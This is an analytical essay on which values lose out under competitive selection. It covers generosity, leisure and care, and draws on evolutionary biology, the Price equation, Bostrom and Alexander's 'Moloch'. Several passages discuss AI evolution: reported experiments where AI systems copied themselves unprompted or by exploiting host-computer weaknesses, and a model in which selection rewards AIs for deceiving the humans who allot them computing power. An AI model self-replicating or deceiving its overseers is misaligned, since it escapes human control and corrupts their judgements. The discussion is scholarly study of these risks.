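# Values that lose out under competition: which goods always carry a fitness cost, and what can keep them alive

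## How competition selects among values

Suppose two communities start with the same population, land and skills, but the first spends a tenth of its income on strangers who can never repay it, while the second invests that tenth in its own growth. If nothing else changes, the second community will eventually hold almost all of their combined wealth and population. This can happen without the second attacking the first, and without anyone in either community changing their mind about generosity.

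People value many things for their own sake, including care for the helpless, leisure, art, sacred commitments and rich conscious experience. Such a thing is a *costly good* if those who pursue it grow more slowly than rivals who do not. Most of the exact tools for studying costly goods come from evolutionary biology, and many of the cases come from economics and history. Writers on the long-run future also study them, because digital minds that could copy themselves might go through thousands of generations in the time people take for one.

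Giving away a tenth of its income slows the first community's growth only if the money would otherwise have been reinvested. Suppose each community earns 10% of its capital every year, consumes half of that income and reinvests the other half, so that its capital grows by 5% a year. If the givers take their gift out of reinvestment, their capital grows by 4%. After a century they are about 50 times richer than when they began, while their neighbours are about 130 times richer, and the givers' share of the joint wealth has fallen from a half to 28%. If they consume less instead, they keep pace with their neighbours. The gift may also earn something back, such as a reputation that attracts trading partners, and a full account of its cost has to subtract any such *hidden advantage*.

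### What selection needs

In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and parents resemble their offspring in how much they contribute to later generations. A population that meets these conditions will change over time as these differences compound. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and pointed out that culture would work as well as genes. The same reasoning applies to organisms, but also to molecules, cells, populations and species.

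The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, compared the standard versions of these conditions and found that they require less than they seem to. Fitness need not be inherited. If tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height gives that generation no advantage. And offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation.

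That looseness allows firms, states and practices to count, though all of them copy themselves imprecisely. A firm opens branches, managers it trained leave to found other firms, and rivals imitate its methods. States found colonies, and other states borrow their constitutions. Parents and teachers pass on habits of giving, saving or prayer. Imprecise copying slows selection but doesn't stop it. Some competition among firms is only culling, in which weak firms go bankrupt and none reproduce. Godfrey-Smith treats culling as only part of natural selection. It still changes which values guide the use of resources, because the surviving firms take over the customers and premises of those that failed.

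The logic of selection extends easily to levels above and below the organism, but showing that the effect is strong there is much harder. Lewontin complained that biologists had a great deal of theory about such selection and almost no direct evidence for it. Selection at different levels can also pull in opposite directions. In the mould *Aspergillus*, one mutant particle spreads inside the cell by suppressing the normal kind, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies, so a mixture persists. A similar conflict exists in a community whose households are expected to give away a tenth of their income. Households that secretly keep their tenth may outgrow those that give it, even where the community as a whole benefits from its reputation for generosity.

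Digital minds would satisfy the inheritance condition better than any organism, because software copies exactly. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels expect AI systems to meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution soon, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of their April 2026 paper. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that people have fully domesticated today's systems, as breeders have dogs, and that a system gains nothing by scheming if scheming does not affect whether it is copied. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish this "breeding" from an "ecosystem" in which systems copy themselves without control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting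 weaknesses in host computers. Boudry agrees that the ecosystem would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides disagree about how close it is and how safely breeders can choose among systems they know only from outward behaviour.

Selection affects which values survive both in an ecosystem, where systems spread because they are good at spreading, and under breeding, where people choose which systems to run. Breeding leaves much room for human preference, but also for error. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each design receives. If deceiving the human judges gets a system more computing power than its real ability would, selection in the model favours both ability and deception.

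### Fitness and the arithmetic of a small cost

*Fitness* here means the rate at which a type, such as a gene, a practice or a kind of agent, grows in number or resources relative to its rivals. Textbooks often count offspring instead, but Godfrey-Smith shows that this ignores how soon the offspring arrive. If every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day, both leave two offspring. Yet A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of about 1.41, so after ten days the ratio of A to B has risen 32-fold. Delay alone therefore lowers fitness, including for a community that raises as many children as its neighbours but raises them later.

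Fitness also depends on surroundings. Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman's group on RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. When an inhibiting chemical was present, the ordinary type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Because a trait can greatly reduce fitness in one setting and not in another, the design of institutions matters a great deal to whether a good that reduces fitness survives.

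The basic calculation is short. Let one type multiply each generation by (1 − c) times whatever factor its rival multiplies by, where c is the cost. The odds of the first type against the second, meaning the ratio of their sizes, then shrink by the factor (1 − c) every generation:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1 − c)^t

If a value has 1% lower fitness than its rival, the ratio of its holders to the rival's halves about every 69 generations. After 1,000 generations, the ratio is about 0.004% of its starting level. The rival's own growth rate cancels out of this ratio, so the result is the same whether the population is growing or shrinking.

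| Cost per generation (c) | Generations for the odds to halve | Odds left after 100 generations | Odds left after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 0.003% | effectively none |

A head start helps givers surprisingly little. If they begin as 99% of the population and bear a fitness cost of 1%, they fall to half the population after about 457 generations and to 0.4% after 1,000. The time this takes depends on the length of a generation. At 25 years each, 69 human generations take about 1,700 years, which is longer than almost any state has lasted and leaves time for a great deal to intervene. Software that copies itself every day would go through 69 generations in ten weeks.

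Fitness costs in nature can be far larger. In evening primroses, Lewontin reports, pollen carrying one variant of a gene beats pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1, enough to cut the loser's frequency tenfold in 2.3 generations. He concluded that biologists should hardly ever find such a gene unless selection at some other level opposes the loss. A similar but weaker inference may hold for human practices. If a practice appears to carry a high fitness cost but is old and common, something may be offsetting that cost. The inference is weaker because a cost of 0.1% would have had barely any visible effect in all of recorded history.

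The formula treats c as constant, but real conditions fluctuate. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study lineages whose members choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation, with the same result for every member who chooses it. A lineage that always picks the same action eventually dies out, even if that action usually succeeds. Long-run growth is fastest when a lineage divides its members between the actions in proportion to each one's chance of success. Near that optimum, the loss in growth rises roughly with the square of the error. If the two actions are equally likely to succeed, a lineage that puts 55% of its members on one of them loses about 0.5% of growth per generation, and one that puts 60% there loses about 2%. When the best way of life is a balance of this kind, small departures from it slow growth only slightly. Giving away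 resources that would otherwise be reinvested slows growth more, because even for small gifts the loss is roughly proportional to the amount given.

None of this requires scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster takes a growing share while both increase. Under scarcity, a type that loses share also shrinks in number. In the *Malthusian condition*, named after the economist Thomas Malthus, the population grows until average resources per agent are close to the minimum needed for survival and copying, and then stops growing. A type that multiplies at 99% of the rate of its now dominant rival then has about 1% fewer members in each generation. The givers also no longer have a comfortable surplus, so the tenth they give away must come out of what they need to survive.

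### The Price equation

Shares of a population are only part of the story, because people also change their minds. In the early 1970s George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, published an equation that keeps the two kinds of change apart. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the amount of some trait in each member of the population, such as the share of income a household gives away, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. Fitness, w, is scaled so that its average is one, and Δz is the change in the trait from a member to that member's successors. The first term on the right, the *selection term*, is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is negative when households that give more grow more slowly. The second, the *transmission term*, is the average change between members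 and their successors, weighted by fitness. It includes changes due to teaching, conversion, imitation and deliberate redesign.

Suppose the two communities in the example are the same size and giving a tenth of income lowers fitness by 1% per generation. Relative fitness is then about 0.995 for the givers and 1.005 for the others. The selection term is −0.025 percentage points, so the average gift falls from 5% of income to 4.975%. If one in every 200 successors of the second community takes up giving, and no giver's successor ever stops, the transmission term is +0.025 points and the average does not change. If conversion continues at that rate indefinitely, givers remain half the population. At half that rate, they settle at a quarter. A low rate of conversion can therefore offset a small fitness disadvantage as long as most converts move toward giving.

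Minds that design their successors would make the transmission term very large. Harris shows that without redesign, average fitness can only rise or stay level, which is Fisher's fundamental theorem. Once AIs design their own successors, average fitness can fall, because the model allows a program to design a less fit one. But if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself, this copying restores selection pressure and fitness climbs to the highest reachable value.

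Critics have called the equation a tautology and likened it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, accepts the word in a mathematical sense, because the equation restates total change exactly and assumes nothing about its causes. Gardner adds that a child new to football needs exactly Cruyff's advice. The critics' point is a useful restraint when applying the equation to values, since the equation does not show that generosity loses. Anyone who predicts that it will has to argue that the selection term stays negative after every hidden advantage is counted, that no workable institution could fully remove the disadvantage, and that transmission will not offset what remains.

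### Labour, values and the things valued

If machines come to do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, human values would not necessarily lose out along with human workers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a parent who hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent values. The children contribute nothing to the work, and the parent could replace the guard with a stronger one without caring any less for the children.

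Human values could still compete even if machines outwork people. As long as people still own the machines and can make them do what their owners want, human aims could have as capable a workforce behind them as any rival's. Controlling machines this way is a hard technical problem.

Even if both communities had equal workforces, with the same machines, the first would still grow more slowly, because it gives a tenth of its income to strangers every year while the second reinvests that share. The difference in growth would then come entirely from what the owners want and from the upkeep of the things they care about, so better labour could not remove it. Which valued things slow growth in this way, and what could keep them alive?

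## When a fitness cost is irreducible

A good has an *irreducible fitness cost* if, under every workable institution, those who pursue it (its carriers) grow more slowly than the best rival that drops the good but keeps its useful by-products. An institution is any arrangement of rules, rewards and penalties, such as a merchants' guild or a tax. It is workable if it pays for itself and survives competition from people outside it.

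In symbols, let g(carriers, I) be the growth rate of the good's carriers under institution I, and g(rival, I) the growth rate of the best rival under the same institution. The irreducible cost is the smallest value that the gap

g(rival, I) − g(carriers, I)

takes across all workable institutions. If that smallest value is zero or less, at least one institution lets the good pay its way, and the good only looks costly.

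### Thirty hours of leisure

The choice of rival can change the answer. Suppose a person has 80 hours a week left after sleep, meals and chores, and spends 50 of them working and 30 at leisure. Ten of the leisure hours restore the capacity to work, and the other 20 are pleasant but add nothing to output. A rested person produces one unit per hour of work, and a person who never rests produces 0.6.

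| Way of life | Hours of leisure | Hours of work | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leisure | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| No leisure | 0 | 80 | 48 |
| Restorative leisure only | 10 | 70 | 70 |

The usual defence of leisure, that tired people work badly, justifies only the first 10 of the 30 hours. A person who takes all 30 does slightly better than someone who never rests, but the strongest rival rests for 10 hours, works the other 20 and produces 40% more than the person who takes all 30. If upkeep takes 40 units a week, this rival has 30 units left to reinvest, while the person with full leisure has 10.

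### Costs that better arrangements can remove

Some costs look irreducible because nobody can escape them alone. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Schelling, begins with a 1969 report on why ice hockey players would not choose to wear helmets. Some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet the Taipei Times (2005) reported that players almost always favour a rule requiring helmets when they vote in secret ballots. Any edge from playing without a helmet is over opponents who wear one, so if everyone wears one, everyone is safer and nobody is at a disadvantage.

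A race of this kind can end by agreement, because every party prefers that they all stop. The agreement may still be hard to reach. For example, rival states that would all like smaller arsenals need some way to check that the others have disarmed. But better inspection would help all of them.

Agreement cannot end a conflict with a rival that does not want the good at all. The extreme case is the locust, a hypothetical agent that values only its own expansion. It would vote against a rule that slows expansion, even in a secret ballot. Others could restrain it, but it would not share in any benefit from slowing down.

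Popular accounts of ruinous competition often fail to distinguish competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition that harms only the losers. An entry on the AI Alignment Forum describes "Moloch", a name for such competition, as a trap that leaves everyone worse off, then quotes the writer Scott Alexander's account of competitors who give up one value after another to gain an edge. If the competitors cared about those values, they are in a trap and have a reason to negotiate, but if the winners never cared, they have lost nothing and only the losers want a way out.

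Another removable cost comes from the difficulty of giving an AI a good aim. It may be easier to train a system to pursue something measurable than to make it care about human welfare itself. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), an AI that has learned to care about a measurable proxy for people's welfare makes the same agreement with them as an AI that cares about the welfare itself, but more weakly. Owners with good aims may have to spend extra time and money to avoid this, though better engineering could spare them the expense.

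Engineering cannot remove a disadvantage that comes from what a group values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of a group that values many human lives and cannot credibly threaten to destroy them, so callous groups have the advantage in extortion. The group would have this problem even if its AI systems did exactly what it wanted. The disadvantage may still be reducible if potential victims could bind themselves never to give in, because callous groups would then gain nothing from extortion.

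The weakness of human labour drops out of the comparison, since both sides can use the same machines.

Finally, a fitness cost may exist only under present laws. The philosopher Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that the way a society is set up partly determines which types are fit. Suppose the owners of a factory clean its waste water because they love the river, while a competitor dumps its waste for free. The cleaner factory loses business. If the damage downstream exceeds the cost of cleaning, a charge on dumping equal to that damage would reverse the cleaner factory's disadvantage and make the region as a whole richer.

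### Three tests

**Could a substitute that uses fewer resources give the same advantage?** Many flamboyant displays bring a hidden advantage because they are hard to fake, as when an expensive watch serves as evidence of wealth. But Bostrom notes that professional lenders rely more on bank statements and ownership certificates than on watches and designer suits. He expects that auditors able to inspect a client directly could one day verify other qualities too, using far fewer resources than flamboyant display does. Where they can, the display no longer brings that advantage but still carries a fitness cost.

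*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how a trait can lose its advantage when a substitute appears. In the paper's model, some copies of an AI system spend part of their resources on serving people, which slows their replication. Now and then a failure hits every copy at once, and people restore the copies that served them. Service therefore works as insurance, and selection can favour some of it even though it slows growth in every normal generation. Suppose that failures come in 2% of generations, that service uses 10% of a copy's resources, and that people always recognise which copies served them. The fastest-growing system then has 20% of its copies serving people. If the system can also restore itself, this share falls, reaching zero once the system's own capacity for restoration is about a fifth of what people provide.

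Leisure has the same weakness. If a treatment restored a worker in two hours instead of ten, the best rival could work 78 hours. The gap in weekly output would grow from 20 units to 28, even though the person with 30 hours of leisure had not changed.

**If an institution rewards the good, who pays?** It isn't enough for the good to benefit society in general. When service to people makes them richer and they spend the gains on all AI systems alike, Lo and Zhao show, systems that served nobody gain just as much and have no costs to recover. The reward has to reach the carriers. If people judge correctly in a fraction s of cases whether a copy served them, and reward it with a fraction B of its normal growth when they think it did, selection favours full service once

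(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

where c is the cost of serving. With a cost of 10% and judgements that are right 90% of the time, the reward must be at least 12.5%. If people are right only 60% of the time, it must be 50%.

Judging takes effort as well, and everyone benefits from the good behaviour it encourages, so people who leave the judging to others do better than those who judge. In the model, judging dies out if its benefits are shared equally, and even if those who judge get some private benefit, it survives only if enough people already take part. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the same difficulty in human societies that rely on punishment, where honest people who never punish anyone can exploit those who take on the burden of punishing cheats.

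A transfer can shift the carriers' fitness cost to other people. Imagine a community in which half the people take 30 hours of leisure and half take ten. If each of the harder workers gives 10 units a week to someone who takes more leisure, everyone ends up with 60 and neither group outgrows the other. But the community still produces 20 units less for every person who takes 30 hours. Unless the givers get something in return, the growth of both groups has to be counted together.

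The arrangement may not hold against outsiders who do not join. A neighbouring community where everyone takes only ten hours of leisure produces 70 units per person instead of 60. After upkeep of 40, it can reinvest 30 units per person, compared with the first community's 20. Bostrom argues that if any local power favours valued activities at the expense of productivity, selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level", among the powers themselves. A power that foresees its own decline may cut back on those activities before any rival overtakes it.

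A community with no outside competitors could shelter leisure indefinitely by keeping up the transfer, but it would still lose the 20 units every week.

### Honesty, parental love and a dying stranger

Honesty between trading partners does well on all three tests. Merchants who trust each other can skip inspections and extend credit. Contracts and audits can replace some of that trust, but they cost money. Partners reward honest merchants with more business, and they gain from doing so. An outsider who cheats loses that business, at least where merchants deal with each other repeatedly or hear about each other's conduct. Honesty still carries a fitness cost when nobody could ever discover cheating. A rival who is honest only when there is a risk of discovery avoids that cost, unless other people can discern a merchant's true character.

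Whether parental love survives competition depends on how minds reproduce. Human children need many years of care, and paid carers are an expensive replacement for devoted parents. Bostrom remarks that people who simply wanted as many offspring as possible would do best to donate sperm or eggs. That works only because somebody else loves and raises the children, so it could not become everyone's strategy. Minds running on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, and the copies would need no childhood. A mind that cared nothing for its copies could then multiply at least as fast as one that loved them, and parental love would lose the reproductive advantage that now sustains it.

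Nursing a dying stranger is the hardest of the three to defend on grounds of fitness. The stranger will never repay the care. The nurse may gain a reputation for kindness, but could probably gain it more easily by helping people who will recover and talk about it. Members of a community might take useful risks more readily if they expect care when they are dying, but insurance for members alone would give them the same confidence. Whoever provides the stranger's care gives up resources that a less generous community could reinvest. The part of the care that no substitute, payment or membership rule can account for is a strong candidate for an irreducible cost.

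### Can anyone show that no institution would work?

The definition covers every workable institution, including those nobody has thought of, so a long search that finds no suitable institution may show only that the searchers lacked imagination. Before anyone had devised a charge on pollution, love of a clean river might also have seemed to carry an irreducible fitness cost. The claim that a cost is irreducible can also become circular if its defender dismisses each proposed institution as unworkable.

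One reply is that a general argument can replace the search. Suppose an institution rewards leisure because rested people work well, and someone rests for 30 hours. A rival who works equally well after ten hours of rest collects the same reward and saves 20 hours. Any other institution that rewards the useful by-product has the same problem, because selection will favour whoever supplies that by-product with the least time and resources. If the institution rewards the good itself, someone has to provide the reward, and outsiders who do not contribute have the advantage. On this view, selection gradually removes whatever part of a good does not help its holders compete.

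In the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, one signalling system controls both the production of substances that benefit neighbouring cells and traits that benefit only the cell itself, such as resistance to cyanide. Some biologists suggested that this link protects cooperation, since a cell that ignored the signal would lose the private traits too. But *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* (dos Santos, Ghoul and West, 2018) cites experiments in which, when selection did not favour cooperation, mutants stopped making the shared substance, kept the private trait and outcompeted the cooperators. In the paper's simulations, a link that mutation could not break preserved cooperation. When mutation could break it, cooperation survived only where selection already favoured it because the beneficiaries were close relatives.

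Some goods, however, may be inseparable from the part of them that helps in competition, or so hard to separate that no rival manages it. Bentley, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups*, argue that groups in the earlier simulations did not live long enough to benefit from a link between cooperative traits and traits that serve the individual cell. In their model, groups grow from a single cell to about 200, and cells that stop cooperating can spread within them. Without the link, these cheats make up a quarter of the group by about day 25. With a link of intermediate strength they reach that share by about day 40, and with a complete link they do not reach it within 50 days. Groups with the link last longer and start more new groups, so selection can favour the link even though mutations can break it. Bentley and colleagues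 regard cancer as the best evidence from nature. Animal bodies tie abnormal cell growth to mechanisms that kill the cell or stop it dividing, which makes it harder for a cell to multiply at the body's expense.

Gene data from *P. aeruginosa* are consistent with this but do not settle the dispute. *Cooperation loci are more pleiotropic than private loci* found that, among genes under the signalling system, those for cooperation tend to affect more other traits than those for private benefits, as expected if such links protect cooperation. But dos Santos and colleagues also predict more links where selection already favours cooperation, because the links temporarily keep cheats from spreading.

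Even a permanent link would not favour good things in particular. Dos Santos and colleagues show that such a link can preserve any trait, including one that harms both its bearer and its neighbours. Arguments about minds have a similar limit. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) maintains that knowledge and values cannot be separated in evolved intelligence, because knowledge serves values. If so, no rival could strip out all values and keep the intelligence, but it could still have different values. The same paper warns that AI agents selected for their ability to grow and reproduce independently might evolve values that conflict with human ones.

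Listing institutions therefore can't prove that a fitness cost is irreducible, but evidence can still count for or against the claim. A single institution under which the good's advantages offset its fitness cost, without outside support, refutes it. The strongest support comes from a rival that obtains the good's advantages without the good, as the rewired bacteria did. Where no such rival exists, the advantages may offset the cost. Suppose that people recover only if they take the full 30 hours of leisure, because nobody can relax on a schedule designed for maximum output. A rival who takes ten hours then stays tired and produces 42 units a week, and one who takes none produces 48. The person with 30 hours of leisure produces 50 and outgrows both, but only until somebody invents the two-hour treatment.

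## The argument that open competition removes costly goods

A lean rival threatens a costly good only if it actually appears, passes on its way of life and has time to spread. Written out in full, the argument that open competition removes such goods has five premises:

1. Some goods lower the fitness of those who pursue them, even after counting every hidden advantage.
2. Sooner or later, variants that do without these goods will arise.
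3. Descendants, copies or imitators take after the type they come from, with or without the good.
4. Competition lasts long enough for the difference in growth to compound.
5. Nothing compensates the carriers for what the good costs them.

If all five premises hold, the goods either die out or shrink to a negligible share of the world's population and wealth.

### Bostrom's workers and Alexander's rats

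Bostrom applied the argument to minds running on computers. In one of his scenarios, these minds outsource their functions until nobody conscious is left. In the other, "all work and no fun", they stay conscious but lose most of what they enjoy for its own sake. People like jokes, games, dancing and friendship because a taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, fitness might depend instead on unbroken, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Minds that spent time on jokes or games would then make fewer copies of themselves.

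These workers would not have to be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warned readers not to judge by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their loved ones again. Selection might produce workers who love the work. Pleasure would then survive, but friendship, games and art would still be gone.

Bostrom wants to undermine confidence that evolution tends towards better things, not to predict this future. He argues that past progress is weak evidence of such a tendency. Even if life had died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on a planet where it survived, and would look back on a long record of success.

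In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) tells a similar story about rats. The first rats on an island full of food rest and make great art. After a few generations there are ten thousand of them, as many as the island can feed, and some of each new generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Fewer of its members die, and eventually no rat on the island makes art.

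Suppose the sect begins as 1% of the rats and artists leave 5% fewer descendants per generation. The sect outnumbers the artists after about 90 generations, and after about 270 only one artist is left among 10,000 rats. Suppose instead that the island keeps growing, so that the sect increases by 10% per generation and the artists by 4.5%. After 270 generations, artists are again only one rat in 10,000, but there are more than a billion of them.

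Bostrom distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". In the first, the carriers of a good lose their resources and go extinct. In the second, they survive, perhaps in the same numbers, but their share of the world keeps falling. He considers the second a disaster too, because their rivals would consume space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to better uses. That judgement depends on what one wants. A billion surviving artists would satisfy somebody who only wants art to exist, but not somebody who wants most of the world's resources to support worthwhile lives. The artists' survival is also precarious, since they keep their land only as long as far richer and more numerous rivals respect their property. Bostrom doubts that they could survive in the long run.

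### The spread of farming

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the rise of farming as a historical example of competition taking humanity somewhere few people would have chosen. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so it could support more people. As populations grew and farmers fought hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Stone Age people could not have agreed to prevent this, because they had no means of coordinating across the world.

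Assadi cites a genetic study from 1991 and calls this account a plausible interpretation of such results. Ancient DNA recovered since then supports part of it. Most of Europe's first farmers descended from people who had migrated from Anatolia, and they largely replaced the local foragers, though the two groups also mixed. The account fits the Near East less well. Several genetically distinct populations there took up farming, and people cultivated wild cereals for many centuries before domesticated forms took over. Ancestry also can't show whether farmers won by fighting or by raising more children.

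The shift to farming is good evidence that a way of life can spread because it supports more people, even if it makes them less healthy. It is weaker evidence that competition removes everything that doesn't feed people. Farmers built Stonehenge after thousands of years in which those who spent less labour on monuments could have outnumbered those who spent more. Either the monuments brought some hidden advantage, or they slowed population growth too little for selection to remove them in that time.

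### Kindness as a product of competition

For nearly all of their history, people and their ancestors lived much closer to the Malthusian condition than most people do today, yet they developed kindness, fairness, curiosity and play. It is hard to see how competition could have produced these traits if it reliably destroyed them.

Each of them plausibly helped. Affection binds partners who rescue each other in hard times. Play and curiosity lead to discoveries that an animal would miss if it kept to what already worked. Anger deters cheating, and envy helps stop any one member of a group from becoming too powerful. Ideas such as duty and honour pass these habits on to people who did not learn them from experience. On this view the first premise is false for much of what people value, because cooperative groups outcompete uncooperative ones.

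Whether cooperation wins depends on the details of the game. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* recasts Alexander's examples as a contest in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A single cheat in a population of cooperators is then enough to start a process that ends with no cooperators at all. The result changes if players meet repeatedly and stop helping those who cheated them. Let help cost the giver c, let it be worth b to the receiver, and let w be the chance that the two will meet again. Players who return help for help can then hold out against cheats if

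w × b > c

If help costs one unit and brings three, cooperation can last as long as the chance of another meeting is above one in three.

For real cooperation, the parties must not only meet repeatedly but also have something to gain from each other and be able to communicate, remember past conduct and catch cheats. They must also be roughly equal in power. One member can be stronger than any other, but if it is stronger than all the others combined, they can't make it keep its commitments.

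Values like honesty also depend on nobody being able to calculate consequences too well. "Never steal" is a useful rule for people who cannot work out every consequence of a theft. A mind that could might still cooperate most of the time, but it would not need honesty as a value, and it would abandon a partner as soon as it gained by doing so.

Advanced AI could strengthen some of these conditions and remove others. AI systems that could inspect each other's workings would find it harder to cheat and might cooperate far better than people do. They would therefore have less use for loyalty and moral anger, which help people who cannot see into one another's minds.

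The weak are the hardest case for this defence of kindness. If a helper gives up one unit each time and the partner can return only half a unit, the helper loses however often they meet. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, report a similar argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Altruism can evolve among relatives, or among those who benefit each other directly or through reputation, but Hendrycks thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold for AI systems that surpass humans in every kind of thinking. Such systems might have no reason to treat people fairly, even if they treated one another fairly.

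The first premise therefore fails for fairness among equals, at least while they remain equal, but it looks much stronger for care of those who can give nothing back. Play and curiosity fall somewhere between. They increased fitness in the conditions under which people evolved, but Bostrom asks why anyone should expect them to keep doing so.

### Copying errors and deliberate changes

The second and third premises are in tension. Leaner variants arise only if copying is imperfect or someone changes, but they cannot keep their advantage if copying is very poor.

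Poor copying can even protect a type with lower fitness. Harris describes a biological model in which fitness peaks at some ideal value of a trait and offspring differ from their parents at random. When the peak is narrow, many offspring fall outside it and have low fitness. If the typical copying error is as large as the width of the peak, the population grows at only about 62% of the rate at the summit. With the same error, a population on a peak ten times as wide grows at 95% of the rate at its own summit. It can therefore outgrow the population on the narrow peak even if its own peak is a third lower. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

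Digital minds could lose this protection, because they could check every copy against the original. Bostrom agrees that such checks would stop random mutation but doubts that anyone could stop new variants from arising in other ways. Minds will learn, acquire new abilities, combine parts of other minds and pick up new ideas, with effects nobody can fully predict. Preventing all this might require a completely static society. Even that would come too late, since some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make many copies of themselves if they could.

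### When AIs design their successors

Random errors matter less if minds deliberately design the next generation. Harris starts with one program, which designs its successors with certain probabilities. Each successor then does the same. The possible programs form a tree that branches forever and never loops back, because later designs can always become more complex. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allot to its descendants. In each generation,

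amount of a new design = amount of its parent × fitness of the parent × probability that the parent designs it

If 100 units of a parent with fitness 2 produce a certain design 30% of the time, the next generation contains 60 units of that design.

Nothing in the model so far makes fitness rise. If each program can design only one successor, and every successor is a little worse than its parent, fitness falls for as long as the process runs and may approach zero. The fittest program at a given time also doesn't always win. A program with fitness 2 whose descendants all have fitness 2 will lose to a program with fitness 1.5 whose descendants all have fitness 3, because the second program's line is larger from the second generation on. Harris calls the long-run growth rate of a program's descendants its *lineage exponent*. A trait that lowers a program's own fitness, such as curiosity, could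 therefore spread in this model if it led to better successors.

A modest ability to preserve past gains limits how low long-run growth can fall. Suppose that every program has at least a 10% chance of designing a successor no less fit than itself. Harris proves that long-run growth then cannot fall below 10% of the highest fitness of any reachable program. Average fitness may still swing up and down forever, because a successor that keeps its parent's fitness may itself produce much worse designs.

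The climb to the highest reachable fitness requires an upper limit on fitness and a stronger condition, which Harris calls *locking*. Under locking, every program has at least some fixed positive chance of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and only ever makes more locked copies.

For example, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and the chance of locking is 10%. Unlocked programs pass on at most 90% of their growth to other unlocked programs, so the unlocked population can grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with fitness 1.95 grows by a factor of 1.95, so its size relative to the whole unlocked population doubles at least every nine generations or so. Locked lines with lower fitness also fall behind it. The same reasoning applies to locked lines with fitness closer and closer to 2.

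This makes the second and third premises precise for a costly good. Suppose programs with the good cannot exceed a fitness of 1.9, while programs without it can reach 2. Under locking, the share of programs with the good then falls to zero, even if every program designs its successors with great foresight. But if no chain of designs, however long, leads from the first program to one without the good, the highest reachable fitness is 1.9 and the good can last.

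Both of Harris's conditions are hard to meet. A program that copies itself today but might redesign itself tomorrow is not locked. Without an upper limit on fitness, new designs may repeatedly outgrow every older line while producing mostly poor successors, so unfit programs repeatedly become a large part of the population. The model also leaves out alliances, communication and the exchange of code between lines. These omissions matter for the first premise because fairness and trust increase fitness only where programs can deal with each other.

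### Domestic and feral selection

In Harris's model people control fitness, and Boudry and Friederich base their case against Hendrycks on that kind of control. They call a population domesticated when people control its breeding, and feral when it has escaped that control. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not breeding aggressive ones. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Selection acts in all these cases, but it tends to favour selfishness only when people don't control breeding.

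Market competition need not make products less safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand less about how it works.

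But the passengers were paying for their own safety. A market in AI systems would likewise reward kindness to customers, but not kindness to people or animals who buy nothing. Breeders can also want harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality, and these would count as domesticated too.

Breeders may face competition themselves. A company that selects its systems for gentleness at the expense of output may lose business to one that doesn't, and the argument then applies to companies instead of AI systems. Boudry and Friederich reply that consumers, regulators and liability laws shape what is profitable. These influences protect a good as long as those who set the rules value it and no important competitor can escape the rules.

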